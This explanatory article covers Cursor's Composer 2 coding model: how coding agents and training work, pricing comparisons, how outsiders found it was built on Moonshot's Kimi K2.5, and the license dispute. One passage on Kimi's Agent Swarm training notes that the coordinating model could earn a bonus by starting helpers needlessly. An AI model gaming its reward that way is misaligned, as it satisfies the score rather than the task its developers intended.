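# Cursor's Composer 2 coding model and its Kimi K2.5 base

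## What are Cursor, Composer and Kimi K2.5?

Composer 2 is an AI model for writing software. Anysphere, the company that makes the code editor Cursor, released it on 19 March 2026 at a price far below those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Anysphere built it on Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had put online for anyone to download about seven weeks earlier. The launch post did not mention Kimi K2.5, but outsiders worked out the connection within about a day. People then argued about the license, how much of the model was Anysphere's own work, and whether American companies should build on Chinese models.

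### Cursor and its maker

Cursor is a program for writing and editing code. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, Google back $2.3B round for AI code editor startup Cursor* (2025), the company Anysphere made it by modifying Microsoft's open-source editor VS Code and adding language models that generate code and fix bugs. Anysphere is usually called Cursor too, so the name can mean the program or the company.

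The product dates from 2023 and grew very fast. In November 2025 the company raised $2.3 billion at a valuation of $29.3 billion, roughly triple its valuation a few months earlier, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup Cursor Raises Funds at $29.3 Billion Valuation* (2025). The venture firms Accel and Coatue led the round, and Google and Nvidia joined it. Annualized revenue had just passed $1 billion, and The Decoder put the staff at a little over 300. Four months later, in the week after Composer 2 came out, *The rise and uncertain future of $29 billion AI coding startup Cursor* (Garfinkle, 2026) still used the November valuation. The article profiled the chief executive, Michael Truell, who was 25.

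SpaceX's purchase of the company took effect on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. The product was renamed Grok Build at the end of November.

### What a coding agent does

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. On its own, it can only produce tokens, so it cannot open a file or run a program. A coding agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness, that does those things for it.

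The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, gives a good example of the work, a shortened and disguised version of a real case. One of Cursor's own programs runs a scoring job and retries it up to three times if it fails. A developer complained that the program ended with an error about three failed attempts even though the second and third had succeeded. The complaint was two or three lines long, pointed to 35 lines of one file and to the server logs, and asked for a fix.

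In a session on this task, the harness might first send the model the complaint, general instructions, the format for calling tools, and some information about recent files. The model replies with a request to read the file. The harness reads it and adds the contents to the text, and the model continues from there, perhaps with a request to search the logs. The logs contain warnings from unrelated services, which don't explain the error. The loop in the file doesn't explain it either, because the fault lies in esbuild, a tool that translates the code into an older form of JavaScript before it runs. In the translated version, the variable that records an error keeps its value from one attempt to the next, so an error from the first attempt appears again after a later attempt succeeds.

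To discover this, the model has to look beyond the file the developer named, for instance by running the build and reading the output. It then edits the code, writes a test in which the first attempt fails and the second succeeds, and runs the test. If the test fails, the model reads the output and edits again. Once the test passes, the model stops calling tools and writes the developer a short message.

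Cursor's researchers put this loop in one expression. With x for the task, a₁, a₂ and so on for the model's actions, and y₁, y₂ and so on for what the tools return, the model picks each action from a probability distribution

π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁).

Every choice the agent makes depends on the whole record of the session so far. The record grows with each file and each page of logs, but the model can only use as much of it as fits in the context window, the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. Kimi K2.5 has a window of about 260,000 tokens, which an agent can fill if it reads large files and long logs for hundreds of steps. One complete run from task to result is called a rollout.

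The harness matters a good deal to how well an agent works because it determines which tools the model has, what the model sees at the start, and where commands run. Composer has a few general tools. It can read and edit files, run shell commands, search the codebase for an exact string or by meaning, and search the web. Cursor trains Composer inside the same harness that its customers use, so the model is trained with the tools it will later have. The harness has outlasted the brand and remains in Grok Build, as *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported.

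### How developers train such a model

Training means adjusting a model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine what it outputs. It usually proceeds in the following order. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over trillions of tokens of text, and so learns general knowledge, including programming languages. Continued pretraining repeats this process on a large body of new text chosen for a purpose, which for Composer 2 was mostly code. Next comes fine-tuning on examples, in which the model trains on a smaller collection of requests paired with good responses. This teaches it to carry out a request, whereas a freshly pretrained model might merely continue the text. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

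A company can skip the first stage by starting from an existing model, called the base model. Cursor did this with Composer 2. It continued pretraining the base model on code, ended that stage with a short round of fine-tuning, and then ran large-scale RL.

### Composer 1 and Composer 1.5

Before it had its own agent model, Cursor used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other suppliers for agent work. It also trained smaller models, including Cursor Tab, which suggests completions while a developer types. In the launch post for its first agent model, Cursor's *Composer*, the company said it had learned from that work that developers often want the smartest model that still responds quickly enough to keep them in the flow of coding. Cursor tested this idea with a prototype code-named Cheetah, then released Composer 1 on 29 October 2025 as part of Cursor 2.0, a new version of its editor.

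Cursor built Composer 1 for speed. It said the model generated output four times as fast as similarly capable models, but acknowledged in a footnote that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best models at the time, scored higher on Cursor's internal benchmark. During RL, Cursor also encouraged speed by rewarding the model for using tools economically and making several tool calls at once, and it discouraged unnecessary replies and claims without evidence. The model also learned to write and run unit tests and to fix errors reported by automatic style checkers, although Cursor hadn't specifically trained it to do so. In *Building Cursor Composer*, a talk to engineers, Robinson (2025) described the goal as an agent fast enough to work alongside a developer and smart enough for real software engineering.

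Cursor did not disclose what Composer 1 was built on. On the day of the launch, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) asked in *Composer*, a note on his weblog, whether Cursor had trained the model from scratch or started from an open-weight model such as Qwen or GLM, both Chinese. Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cursor, took questions on the forum Hacker News that day. Rush denied a rumor that Cheetah derived from xAI's Grok, but when asked whether Composer was a fine-tuned version of an existing open model, Rush answered that the team's main focus was on RL. Cursor left the question of Composer's base model unanswered, and it embarrassed the company five months later, in March 2026.

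Cursor released Composer 1.5 on 9 February 2026, going by the date of the release message quoted in TestingCatalog's *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks* (2026). Cursor kept Composer 1's pretrained model and scaled up RL twentyfold, according to the summary in Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*. The new version could reason in "thinking tokens" before acting, and it adjusted their number to the difficulty of the problem. It also introduced self-summarization, in which the model condenses its own work so far so that it can continue past its context window. Cursor still recommended the model for interactive, everyday coding in its user forum announcement, *Introducing Composer 1.5*, but the additions were mostly useful for harder and longer jobs. Composer 2 followed 38 days later.

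Fireworks AI, an inference provider that runs models for other companies on its own hardware, supplied distributed infrastructure for training Composer. RL needs a great deal of inference because the model has to produce enormous numbers of rollouts to be scored. Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, who were both involved, describe the work in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. They also argue that because a model's weights have finite capacity, devoting all of it to software engineering inside Cursor can make the model both better at that job and cheaper to run.

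### Moonshot AI and Kimi K2.5

Moonshot AI develops the Kimi family of models. Its *Kimi K2.5* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists large language models and smaller ones for images and for audio. The company released Kimi K2, a text-only model with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025. K2 Thinking, a version with added reasoning abilities, followed in November. Kimi K2.5, which also accepts images, came out on 27 January 2026.

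All of these are open-weight models, which means anyone can download the parameters, run them on their own machines and train them further. They can be less open than ordinary open-source software, because the training data and code need not be public and the license may carry conditions, as Kimi K2.5's does for large commercial users. They can also be hard to run. Willison (2026) noted in *Kimi K2.5* that the model is a 595-gigabyte download, and he expected that running it at home would take two $10,000 Macs with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

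Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them, about 3 percent, for any one token. It does this with a design called mixture of experts. In a conventional language model, each token passes through a stack of layers and uses every parameter in them. In a mixture of experts, most layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. According to NVIDIA's documentation (2026), 60 of Kimi K2.5's 61 layers each have 384 experts, of which the router selects 8, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The remaining layer is conventional.

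By a rough calculation, the experts hold nearly all of the model's parameters. Each expert has about 44 million, assuming the three weight matrices usual in this design, each 7,168 by 2,048. The 384 experts in each of 60 layers total about 1.01 trillion parameters, while the nine used in each layer for a given token total about 24 billion. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the experts and the operator has to keep all of them loaded.

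The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, shows that K2.5 was itself a product of continued pretraining. Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens of text. To make K2.5, it took a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from near the end of that run and trained it on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, with a larger share of code than before. A further stage on long documents and videos increased the maximum passage length in steps from 4,096 tokens to 262,144. Moonshot then fine-tuned the model on answers generated by its earlier models and several in-house ones, and afterward trained it with RL.

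Two features of that RL stage are relevant to coding. The first, Agent Swarm, teaches the model to divide a large task among copies of itself that work in parallel. Moonshot trained only the coordinating model and kept the helpers fixed, because the final result doesn't show which helper was responsible for success or failure. Early in training, the coordinator received a bonus for starting helpers, because it otherwise tended to do everything alone. It also received a bonus for subtasks the helpers finished, because it could otherwise collect the first bonus by starting helpers needlessly. Agent Swarm cut running time on broad search tasks by a factor of up to 4.5.

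The other feature is meant to shorten the model's output. Moonshot alternated between training phases in which the model had to solve problems within a token budget and phases without a limit. In a trial on K2 Thinking, this reduced output by 25 to 30 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. Shorter output saves money for anyone who runs the model, since providers bill by the token.

By Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K2.5 came close to the best closed models at programming but did not match them. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real bugs from open-source projects, K2.5 solved 76.8 percent, against 80.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 80.0 for GPT-5.2. It trailed Claude by more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent works through a command line. K2.5 scored 50.8 percent on that test, against 59.3 for Claude and 54.0 for GPT-5.2. Moonshot released the weights of the model after fine-tuning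 and RL, so a developer who downloads Kimi K2.5 starts with a model that can already call tools and repair code.

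## What did Cursor release in March 2026, and what did it cost?

Cursor announced Composer 2 and its price on 19 March 2026 in a short blog post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), calling the model "frontier-level at coding". Composer 2 scored well above Composer 1.5 on all three benchmarks in the post. Cursor credited the gains to "our first continued pretraining run", which it said provided "a far stronger base" for reinforcement learning. After that run, Cursor trained the model on long coding tasks, and it claimed that Composer 2 could solve problems requiring hundreds of actions.

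Cursor did not name the base model, and its wording gave readers little reason to suspect an outside one. Composer 1.5 had reused Composer 1's pretrained model, and Cursor could have trained that model further for Composer 2. Co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg that the company had trained Composer 2 only on code. "It won't help you do your taxes," he said, in a remark repeated in The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*. The code-only claim can only apply to Cursor's own training, since Kimi K2.5 had already been trained on general text and images. Even then it is a little too strong, because the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes the data as dominated by code.

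Cursor edited the post after the launch. The newsletter *How Good is Cursor's Composer 2?* (2026) printed a near-copy on the first day, which allows a rough comparison. By 6 April, Cursor had added a sentence about its technical report and had apparently removed one about reducing the cost of serving the model. The report names Kimi K2.5, but the post still named no base model.

The post doesn't give the context window either, but VentureBeat found a figure of 200,000 tokens in Cursor's model documentation at launch. Cursor gave the same figure, with no larger option, in its August 2026 documentation for the next version, Composer 2.5. A 200,000-token window is about a quarter smaller than Kimi K2.5's and far smaller than the roughly one million tokens that OpenAI and Anthropic offered with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

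### Two variants and their prices

Model companies charge separately for input, the tokens that a model reads, and output, the tokens that it writes. Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. A faster variant, Composer 2 Fast, cost three times as much, at $1.50 and $7.50, and Cursor made it the default. According to Cursor, the two are equally intelligent. A Cursor employee said in the forum thread *Only Composer 2 Fast available* that Composer 2 is a single model with a switch called Fast, which users can turn off. The developer Toyama (2026), in *Cursor Composer 2*, attributes the extra speed to priority on the most powerful chips, but gives no source.

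Composer 1.5 had cost $3.50 for input and $17.50 for output. VentureBeat calculated that the standard variant was 86 percent cheaper and Fast 57 percent cheaper. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* page listed prices of $2.50 and $15, and Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Opus 4.6. Constellation Research summarized the launch as "10x cheaper than Opus 4.6 and 5x cheaper than GPT-5.4", which is about right for the standard variant. Opus 4.6 cost only 3.3 times as much as Fast, and GPT-5.4 cost 1.7 times as much as Fast for input and twice as much for output.

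The summary at the top of The Decoder's article lists Composer 2's output price as $1.50. This is an error, since the article's text and table list the correct price of $2.50.

### What a session costs

Suppose a developer gives an agent a job that takes 2 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. The input is large because the session record counts as input again at every step. If the record averages 50,000 tokens, 40 steps add up to 2 million input tokens, even if the model writes only 1,250 tokens per step. Real jobs reach this size. In Cursor's launch thread, *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user posted a log with three requests of 1.6 to 2.3 million tokens each after asking for a small function to replace code in 23 places.

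With prices per million tokens, the cost of the session is

2 × input price + 0.05 × output price.

This session costs about $1.13 on Composer 2, with $1.00 for input and $0.125 for output. The same session costs $3.38 on Fast, $5.75 on GPT-5.4 and $11.25 on Opus 4.6. Input makes up almost nine-tenths of each bill, so input price matters much more to an agent's user than output price.

Most of this input is repeated, though, and providers charge less for it. When a new request begins with text that the provider has just processed, the provider can reuse its stored computations and bill those tokens at a lower "cache read" rate. The table adds these rates and the session's cost with 80 percent of the input cached. The cache read rate for Opus and the $6.25 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for storing new input both come from Cursor's November 2026 price list, *Models & Pricing*. The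 last column assumes that the storage rate applies to all uncached Opus input.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Session, nothing cached | Session, 80% cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $1.13 | $0.65 |
| Composer 2 Fast | $1.50 | $0.35 | $7.50 | $3.38 | $1.54 |
| Composer 1.5 | $3.50 | $0.35 | $17.50 | $7.88 | $2.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $15.00 | $5.75 | $2.15 |
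| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | $11.25 | $4.55 |

Caching makes every model cheaper, but it reduces Composer 2's cost by the smallest proportion. OpenAI and Anthropic charge a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens, while Cursor charged two-fifths. A user in the launch thread noticed this within hours and asked Cursor to reconsider. With caching, Opus costs seven times as much as Composer 2 in the example, down from ten times, and GPT-5.4 costs a little over three times as much, down from five. GPT-5.4 then costs only 40 percent more than Composer 2 Fast.

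OpenAI also charges more for GPT-5.4 when a single prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. A session that fits in Composer's smaller context window stays below that threshold, so the surcharge doesn't affect the comparison.

In late March 2026 users found that standard Composer 2 had stopped reading from the cache, so they lost the cache discount and paid the full price for every token. Cursor's staff acknowledged the fault in the forum thread *Composer 2 Cache Read Issues* (2026), suggested Fast as a workaround, and later announced a fix, which Toyama dates to about 7 April. Toyama adds that some users used up their credit ten times as fast as expected and that switching to Fast saved money. The list prices don't support these claims very well. Losing the cache can make input at most 2.5 times as expensive, and in the example Fast becomes cheaper than uncached Composer 2 only when about 98 percent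 of Fast's input is cached.

### Tokens are not all alike

Prices per token are also hard to compare across companies, because each company's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, cuts it differently. Cursor said in a footnote to its launch post that Anthropic's tokens are about 15 percent smaller than its own and that GPT tokens are similar in size to its own. If so, text that takes 100 tokens in Composer takes about 118 in Claude, and the uncached session would cost about $13.24 on Opus 4.6 instead of $11.25. Cursor adjusted the prices in its launch chart for this difference, which favors Composer.

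A model with low token prices can still be expensive if it needs many more tokens to finish the job. Cursor's researchers found that Composer 2's runs on their own benchmark were about as long as those of other models, which would leave the price ratios roughly unchanged. Some early users reported worse results. The user with the 23 replacements needed five large prompts and thought Opus would have needed one, and another counted 6.4 million tokens in a single run that made thousands of unnecessary changes. These are anecdotes from a thread in which others were delighted with the model's speed. Extra tokens matter more on Fast, where a cached session costs as much as one on GPT-5.4 once it uses 40 percent more tokens. Standard Composer 2 could use seven times as many tokens as Opus before losing its price advantage.

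Toyama published figures from a month of ordinary use. The average request cost $0.19 on standard Composer 2, $0.32 on Fast and $0.90 on Opus 4.6, with cached shares of 88, 78 and 80 percent. Opus cost a little under five times as much as standard and not quite three times as much as Fast. The figures cover one person's usage, and the jobs weren't matched across models. Toyama recommends saving models like Opus for harder problems, which would tend to make their requests larger. Even so, these ratios are probably closer to what a working developer would notice than the tenfold difference in list prices.

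### Fast by default

Fast was the default, so users who didn't change the setting paid the higher price. In March a user complained in *Model reverts to composer-2-fast on each new chat* that the editor kept switching from the standard variant back to Fast, and Cursor's staff confirmed that this was a bug. According to Codersera's *Cursor Keeps Switching to Composer 2 Fast?* (2026), a guide on a recruitment company's blog, an employee denied on 22 March that there was any conspiracy and promised a fix. The guide reports that the bug was still open in mid-May. By then staff had also admitted that Cursor's command-line program accepted requests for standard Composer 2 but ran Fast instead.

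Cursor deliberately made the fast variant the default. In a later thread, *Default model resets to Composer 2.5 Fast*, a user quotes Cursor's staff as saying that they push people toward it "because we think it provides the best experience". That view is reasonable for someone watching the agent work, but less so for an overnight job.

With Composer 2.5, Cursor kept the standard price at $0.50 and $2.50 but raised the price of Fast, the default, even further, to $3 and $15. At the Fast rates, the uncached session costs $6.75, a dollar more than on GPT-5.4, but OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.5, cost twice as much as GPT-5.4.

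### Where the model was available, and how subscribers paid

Cursor offered Composer 2 only through its own products, so companies could not buy it for use in another editor or in products of their own. At launch, it was available in Cursor's editor and an early test version of a new interface called Glass. Users could also run the model in Cursor's cloud agents, from its command-line program, and through its software development kit, which lets programmers call the agent from their own scripts. VentureBeat found no sign that Cursor would sell access to the model separately, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with theirs.

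Most individual customers paid for a monthly plan rather than directly by the token. Each plan had two allowances, which Cursor calls pools. One was for Composer and for Auto, a setting in which Cursor picks the model. The other, the API pool, was for models the user chose from OpenAI, Anthropic and other suppliers, and Cursor measured it in dollars at those models' list prices. A customer comparing plans in *Question about First-party models pool limits* gave the following figures.

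| Plan | Price per month | API pool | Pool for Cursor's own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | $20 | "Generous included usage" |
| Pro+ | $60 | $70 | "Generous included usage" |
| Ultra | $200 | $400 | "Generous included usage" |

Cursor gave no more detail than the last column shows. An employee wrote in *Auto+Composer is there a difference in those plan* that the pool covering Composer grows with the price of the plan, but that Cursor publishes no multiplier, and advised customers to watch the usage meter. Subscribers therefore could not work out in advance how many Composer sessions a plan would cover. The other pool is easier to estimate. In the Pro plan, its $20 pays for about nine of the example's cached sessions on GPT-5.4, or four on Opus 4.6.

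In *Composer 2.5 drains "API limits" instead of "Auto + Composer limits"* (2026), a customer wrote that Composer use should draw on the API pool only after the Composer pool runs out, and complained that Cursor had charged the API pool first. An Ultra subscriber reported in *Cursor no longer allow to go above 100% usage?* that Cursor had automatically switched them to Composer 2 when they reached their limit. Subscribers were therefore often left with Composer 2 once they had used up their allowance for Claude and GPT, regardless of its price per token.

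Cursor charged teams and enterprises the list price for Composer 2 directly, so their bills depended on which variant they used. A team that ran a thousand of the cached sessions in a month would pay about $645 with Fast turned off and $1,535 with it on, compared with $4,550 for Opus 4.6.

By November 2026, Cursor's price list no longer included Composer 2, but it had Composer 2.5 at the same standard price. New individual plans had a single weekly usage pool for Cursor's own models, and customers had to pay for Claude or GPT with prepaid credit.

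## How did the use of Kimi K2.5 come to light?

A developer who goes by Fynn posted the name of Composer 2's base model on X about two and a half hours after the launch. The next day, 20 March 2026, Cursor confirmed that it had started from an open model, and Moonshot AI publicly congratulated Cursor. By 21 March, co-founder Aman Sanger had admitted that Cursor should have mentioned Kimi in its launch post.

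### The first hours

On launch day, Cursor presented Composer 2 as the product of its own research, although the model's parameters had started out as those of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In a post on X, Sanger (2026) described the release as the first anniversary of the company's work training large models, credited a team of about 40 people, and wrote that "every FLOP, token, parameter, and researcher" was dedicated to software engineering. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.)

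The launch post did contain a hint in its mention of continued pretraining. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026) treats this as an acknowledgment that Composer 2 had a base model, though not necessarily an outside one. In *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, Heloir Yan (2026) points out that Kimi K2.5 was missing from every comparison chart in the launch post and in an earlier post, of 11 March, that presented Cursor's private benchmark. This clue was easier to see in hindsight.

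Fynn was not looking for any of this, and described the find as the result of "messing with the OpenAI base URL in Cursor". A base URL is the web address to which a program sends its requests for a model. If a user replaces it with the address of a program on their own computer, the requests arrive there and the user can read them. According to VentureBeat, Fynn had set up a debugging server of this kind and saw the model's identifier in a request that Cursor was sending out:

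accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast

Heloir Yan writes instead that the identifier came back in a response. VentureBeat's version, which places it in the request, fits better with how these services work, because a program has to name the model it wants when it makes a request. "So composer 2 is just Kimi K2.5 with RL," Fynn concluded, and suggested that Cursor at least rename the model. Fynn added in a follow-up that Composer 1.5 had blocked this kind of interception and that the gap in Composer 2 was "probably an oversight". Cursor soon closed the gap, but the identifier was already public. Fynn's post had 444,000 views when Heloir Yan wrote about it and 2.6 million by the time of VentureBeat's article.

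### Hours or days?

The times of the two posts on X show that the gap between the launch and the discovery was shorter than the days reported in some accounts. X builds the time of posting into the number in each post's web address. Dividing that number by 2²², dropping the remainder and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970.

Fynn's post appeared 2 hours and 28 minutes after Cursor's launch announcement on 19 March. Both times are calculated from the numbers in the posts' addresses. The announcement's address, which appears in a saved copy of Sanger's post, contains the number 2034668943676244133, which gives 16:30 UTC, or 9:30 in the morning in San Francisco. The number for Fynn's post is 2034706304875602030, which gives 18:59 UTC. A customer who asked Cursor about Kimi in the forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* linked to Fynn's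 post.

Time zones may explain some of the confusion. In Beijing, where Moonshot is based, it was already 2:59 a.m. on 20 March, the date Heloir Yan gives for the discovery. Heloir Yan also places the discovery on a Wednesday night, which can't be right because the launch was on a Thursday. Much of the press coverage also came later. The Decoder added the news to its launch article on 21 March, and eWeek reported it on 23 March.

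### Reading the identifier

Observers treated the identifier as a short history of the model. Some of it is plain, but two parts are guesswork.

| Part | Likely meaning | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| accounts/anysphere/models | A model in Anysphere's account with a hosting company | Clear. Fireworks AI uses addresses of this form. |
| kimi-k2p5 | Kimi K2.5, with "p" for the decimal point | Clear as a name |
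| rl | Reinforcement learning | Nearly certain, since Cursor had said that it used RL |
| 0317 | 17 March, two days before the launch | A guess |
| s515 | Step 515 of a training run | A guess; it could also be a version number |
| fast | The Fast variant, which was the default | Likely |

*The Base Model Controversy* says only that 0317 and s515 "resemble" a date and a training step. If 0317 is a date, it could be the day a training run began, the day it ended, or the day someone uploaded the result. A starting date seems the least likely, because it would have left Cursor two days to train, test and deploy the model. A step in RL is one update of the model's weights after a batch of scored attempts, so 515 would be a plausible count. Heloir Yan also finds the model's version in the string, and the identifier itself doesn't rule that out.

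The identifier was good evidence that Kimi K2.5 was involved, because Cursor had no obvious reason to put a competitor's name on an unrelated model, in a place customers were never supposed to see. It wasn't proof, since engineers can call a file anything they like, and a label can be out of date or describe an experiment that later changed. It was also an incomplete description of what Cursor had done with Kimi K2.5. It omitted the continued pretraining stage, as did Fynn's summary, "just Kimi K2.5 with RL".

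### The matching tokenizer

The second piece of evidence came from Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, who wrote on X that Composer 2's tokenizer was identical to Kimi's and that Composer 2 was almost certainly Moonshot's model with further training. Du later deleted the post, so its contents are known from other people's accounts. King of Computer Media's *Embarrassing! Cursor's self-developed programming model Composer 2 was caught* (2026) dates the post to later on 19 March and reports that Du relied on the identifier as well as the tokenizer, so Du must have written it after Fynn's post.

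Tokenizers cut text differently because each has its own vocabulary of fragments. One might keep a rare function name whole while another splits it into three. An outsider can often compare tokenizers without access to the model, because services that bill by the token usually report how many tokens each request used. They can send odd strings, such as rare words, long runs of spaces or mixed Chinese and English, and compare the counts with those from a published tokenizer. A single match is weak evidence, but exact matches on hundreds of such strings are very unlikely unless the vocabularies are the same.

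A tokenizer match is strong evidence because a model's parameters depend on its vocabulary. The model's first layer stores a list of numbers for each token, and its last layer scores each token as a candidate for the next one. If a developer switches tokenizers, those numbers no longer correspond to the right tokens, and the model has to relearn them. Anyone who trains an existing model further therefore has a good reason to keep its tokenizer, while a company training a model from scratch can choose any tokenizer.

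The tokenizer match was not conclusive, because a company can train an entirely new model with Kimi's tokenizer. A tokenizer is a small set of files that works without the model's weights. For instance, *Kimi K3 fast tokenizer*, posted on Hugging Face by prince-canuma, is a converted copy of a later Moonshot model's tokenizer that anyone can load. A company might have a technical reason to reuse a tokenizer, since distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is simpler when both split text in the same way. A match also would not show which Kimi model Cursor had used. Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2 further, so the two would normally share a vocabulary.

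The model identifier and the tokenizer were much stronger evidence together than separately. The identifier included the exact model's name but was only a label. The tokenizer was part of the running system, so a stray file name could not explain why it matched Kimi's. For both to be misleading, Cursor would have had to train its own model from scratch, use Kimi's tokenizer, and then name the model after Kimi.

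### Moonshot's two reactions

Du also used the post to ask Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, why the company was not respecting Moonshot's license or paying any fees. Two other Moonshot employees wrote that Cursor had not obtained permission for its use of Kimi K2.5, according to *The Base Model Controversy*, and they deleted their posts too.

On 20 March Moonshot's official Kimi account took the opposite position. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it congratulated the Cursor team on the launch and wrote, "We are proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation." Moonshot praised Cursor's continued pretraining and RL as the kind of work it wanted to see built on open models. It also said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI's platform "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". *The Base Model Controversy* notes that Moonshot had edited the post and that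 the original wording was no longer visible.

Neither company has explained the reversal. Heloir Yan thinks the agreement had existed all along and that Moonshot's business side had not told its researchers. *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5* mentions speculation that Cursor paid for a license once the posts had spread, but settles on a misunderstanding that Cursor cleared up in private. A misunderstanding is plausible, because a researcher at Moonshot might well not know the customers of a hosting company. Moonshot's statement doesn't prove it, though, since it is in the present tense and gives no date for the partnership. Whether the arrangement satisfied the license is a separate question.

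Fynn's post came first, and Du drew on it. The Decoder later got this order wrong when it wrote that the connection "only came out after Kimi employees dug into the model themselves".

### Cursor's confirmation and apology

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, gave the company's first public confirmation on 20 March, writing on X, "Yep, Composer 2 started from an open-source base!" He said that most of the computation behind the final model was Cursor's own, that the company was following the license, and that it would do full pretraining in the future.

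According to VentureBeat, this reply came "within hours" of the discovery. Sanger (2026) shared Robinson's post at 4:57 p.m. on 20 March, but the surviving copy doesn't show the time zone. Robinson therefore replied at most 22 hours after Fynn's post if the time was in UTC, or at most 29 hours after it if the time was in California. Either way, the launch, discovery and confirmation all happened within about a day.

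Robinson had not named Kimi, and people kept asking. He then wrote, in capitals, that the model was Kimi K2.5, "since people really want me to say this". According to *Cursor dodged the huge bullet*, he quoted Moonshot's congratulation in this admission. If so, Moonshot had officially named the base model before Cursor did. Heloir Yan reads this as an attempt to play the matter down, abandoned only under pressure. That seems fair about the name, but Robinson's first reply had already conceded the main point to anyone who had seen the identifier.

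Sanger was more direct, writing, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog." He promised that Cursor would "fix that for the next model" but did not explain the omission. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quoted him in its update of 21 March. TechCrunch reported the same admission, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

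Fireworks AI, the third company involved, has also confirmed the connection. Its article about the later Moonshot model, *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*, describes Composer 2 as building on "Kimi 2.5".

Cursor named the base model in its *Composer 2 Technical Report*, published in late March. In the post introducing the report, *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush identified Kimi K2.5 in the second sentence as the "open base model" that training started from. Rush also thanked the team behind Kimi K2.5, Fireworks, and the developers of several open-source tools.

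## Did Cursor comply with the Kimi K2.5 license?

Cursor probably did not comply if the public license was the only one that applied. That license requires large commercial users to show the name "Kimi K2.5" in their product. Cursor was large enough, and it almost certainly did not show the name at launch. However, Moonshot AI described Cursor's access to the model through Fireworks AI as authorized, and a private agreement can replace a public license. Nobody has published that agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it waived the display requirement or when it took effect.

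### The MIT license and Moonshot's addition

The MIT license is one of the shortest and most common open-source licenses. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute, sublicense and sell software for free. Anyone who passes on a copy, or a substantial part of one, must include the copyright notice and the license text. The license also disclaims all warranties.

Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which came with Kimi K2, repeats this text and adds one sentence at the end. Under that sentence, anyone who uses the software "(or any derivative works thereof)" for a commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2" on its user interface. The K2.5 license has the same sentence with only the name changed, according to a copy that a commenter posted in *Kimi Released Kimi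 K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, a January 2026 Hacker News thread.

The ordinary MIT condition applies only to people who pass on copies. Cursor's customers never received Composer 2's weights, only output from a model running on a server, so the ordinary license would not have required Cursor to tell them anything. Moonshot's sentence applies to use in a product, so it also covers a company that keeps the model on its own servers. It doesn't require payment, though, and the license grants permission "free of charge". Moonshot's Yulun Du complained on X that Cursor was paying no fees, but the public license doesn't require any.

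### The case for a breach

The website BestHub set out the case against Cursor, which depends on three claims: that Composer 2 is Kimi K2.5 or a derivative of it, that Cursor's revenue exceeds the threshold, and that the name was missing from the interface.

US copyright law defines a derivative work as one based on an existing work, such as a translation or an adaptation. Composer 2 fits the ordinary sense of the term, because Cursor made it by adjusting Kimi K2.5's parameters through further training. Lee Robinson of Cursor pointed out that Cursor's own training accounted for most of the computation used to create the model, but the clause makes no exception for heavily modified versions.

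In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a mailing-list discussion of the Kimi K2 license, Duan (2025) raised a harder case, asking whether the clause would apply to someone who only used Kimi to clean a dataset and then trained their own model on it. That model would contain none of Kimi's parameters, whereas Composer 2 started with all of them.

The license appears to cover the model's weights, although it refers to "software", which might mean only code. The European Open Source AI Index's entry for *Kimi K2.5* lists the Modified MIT License as the license of the model itself. It also reports no code in the model's GitHub repository, so the license would cover very little if it excluded the weights.

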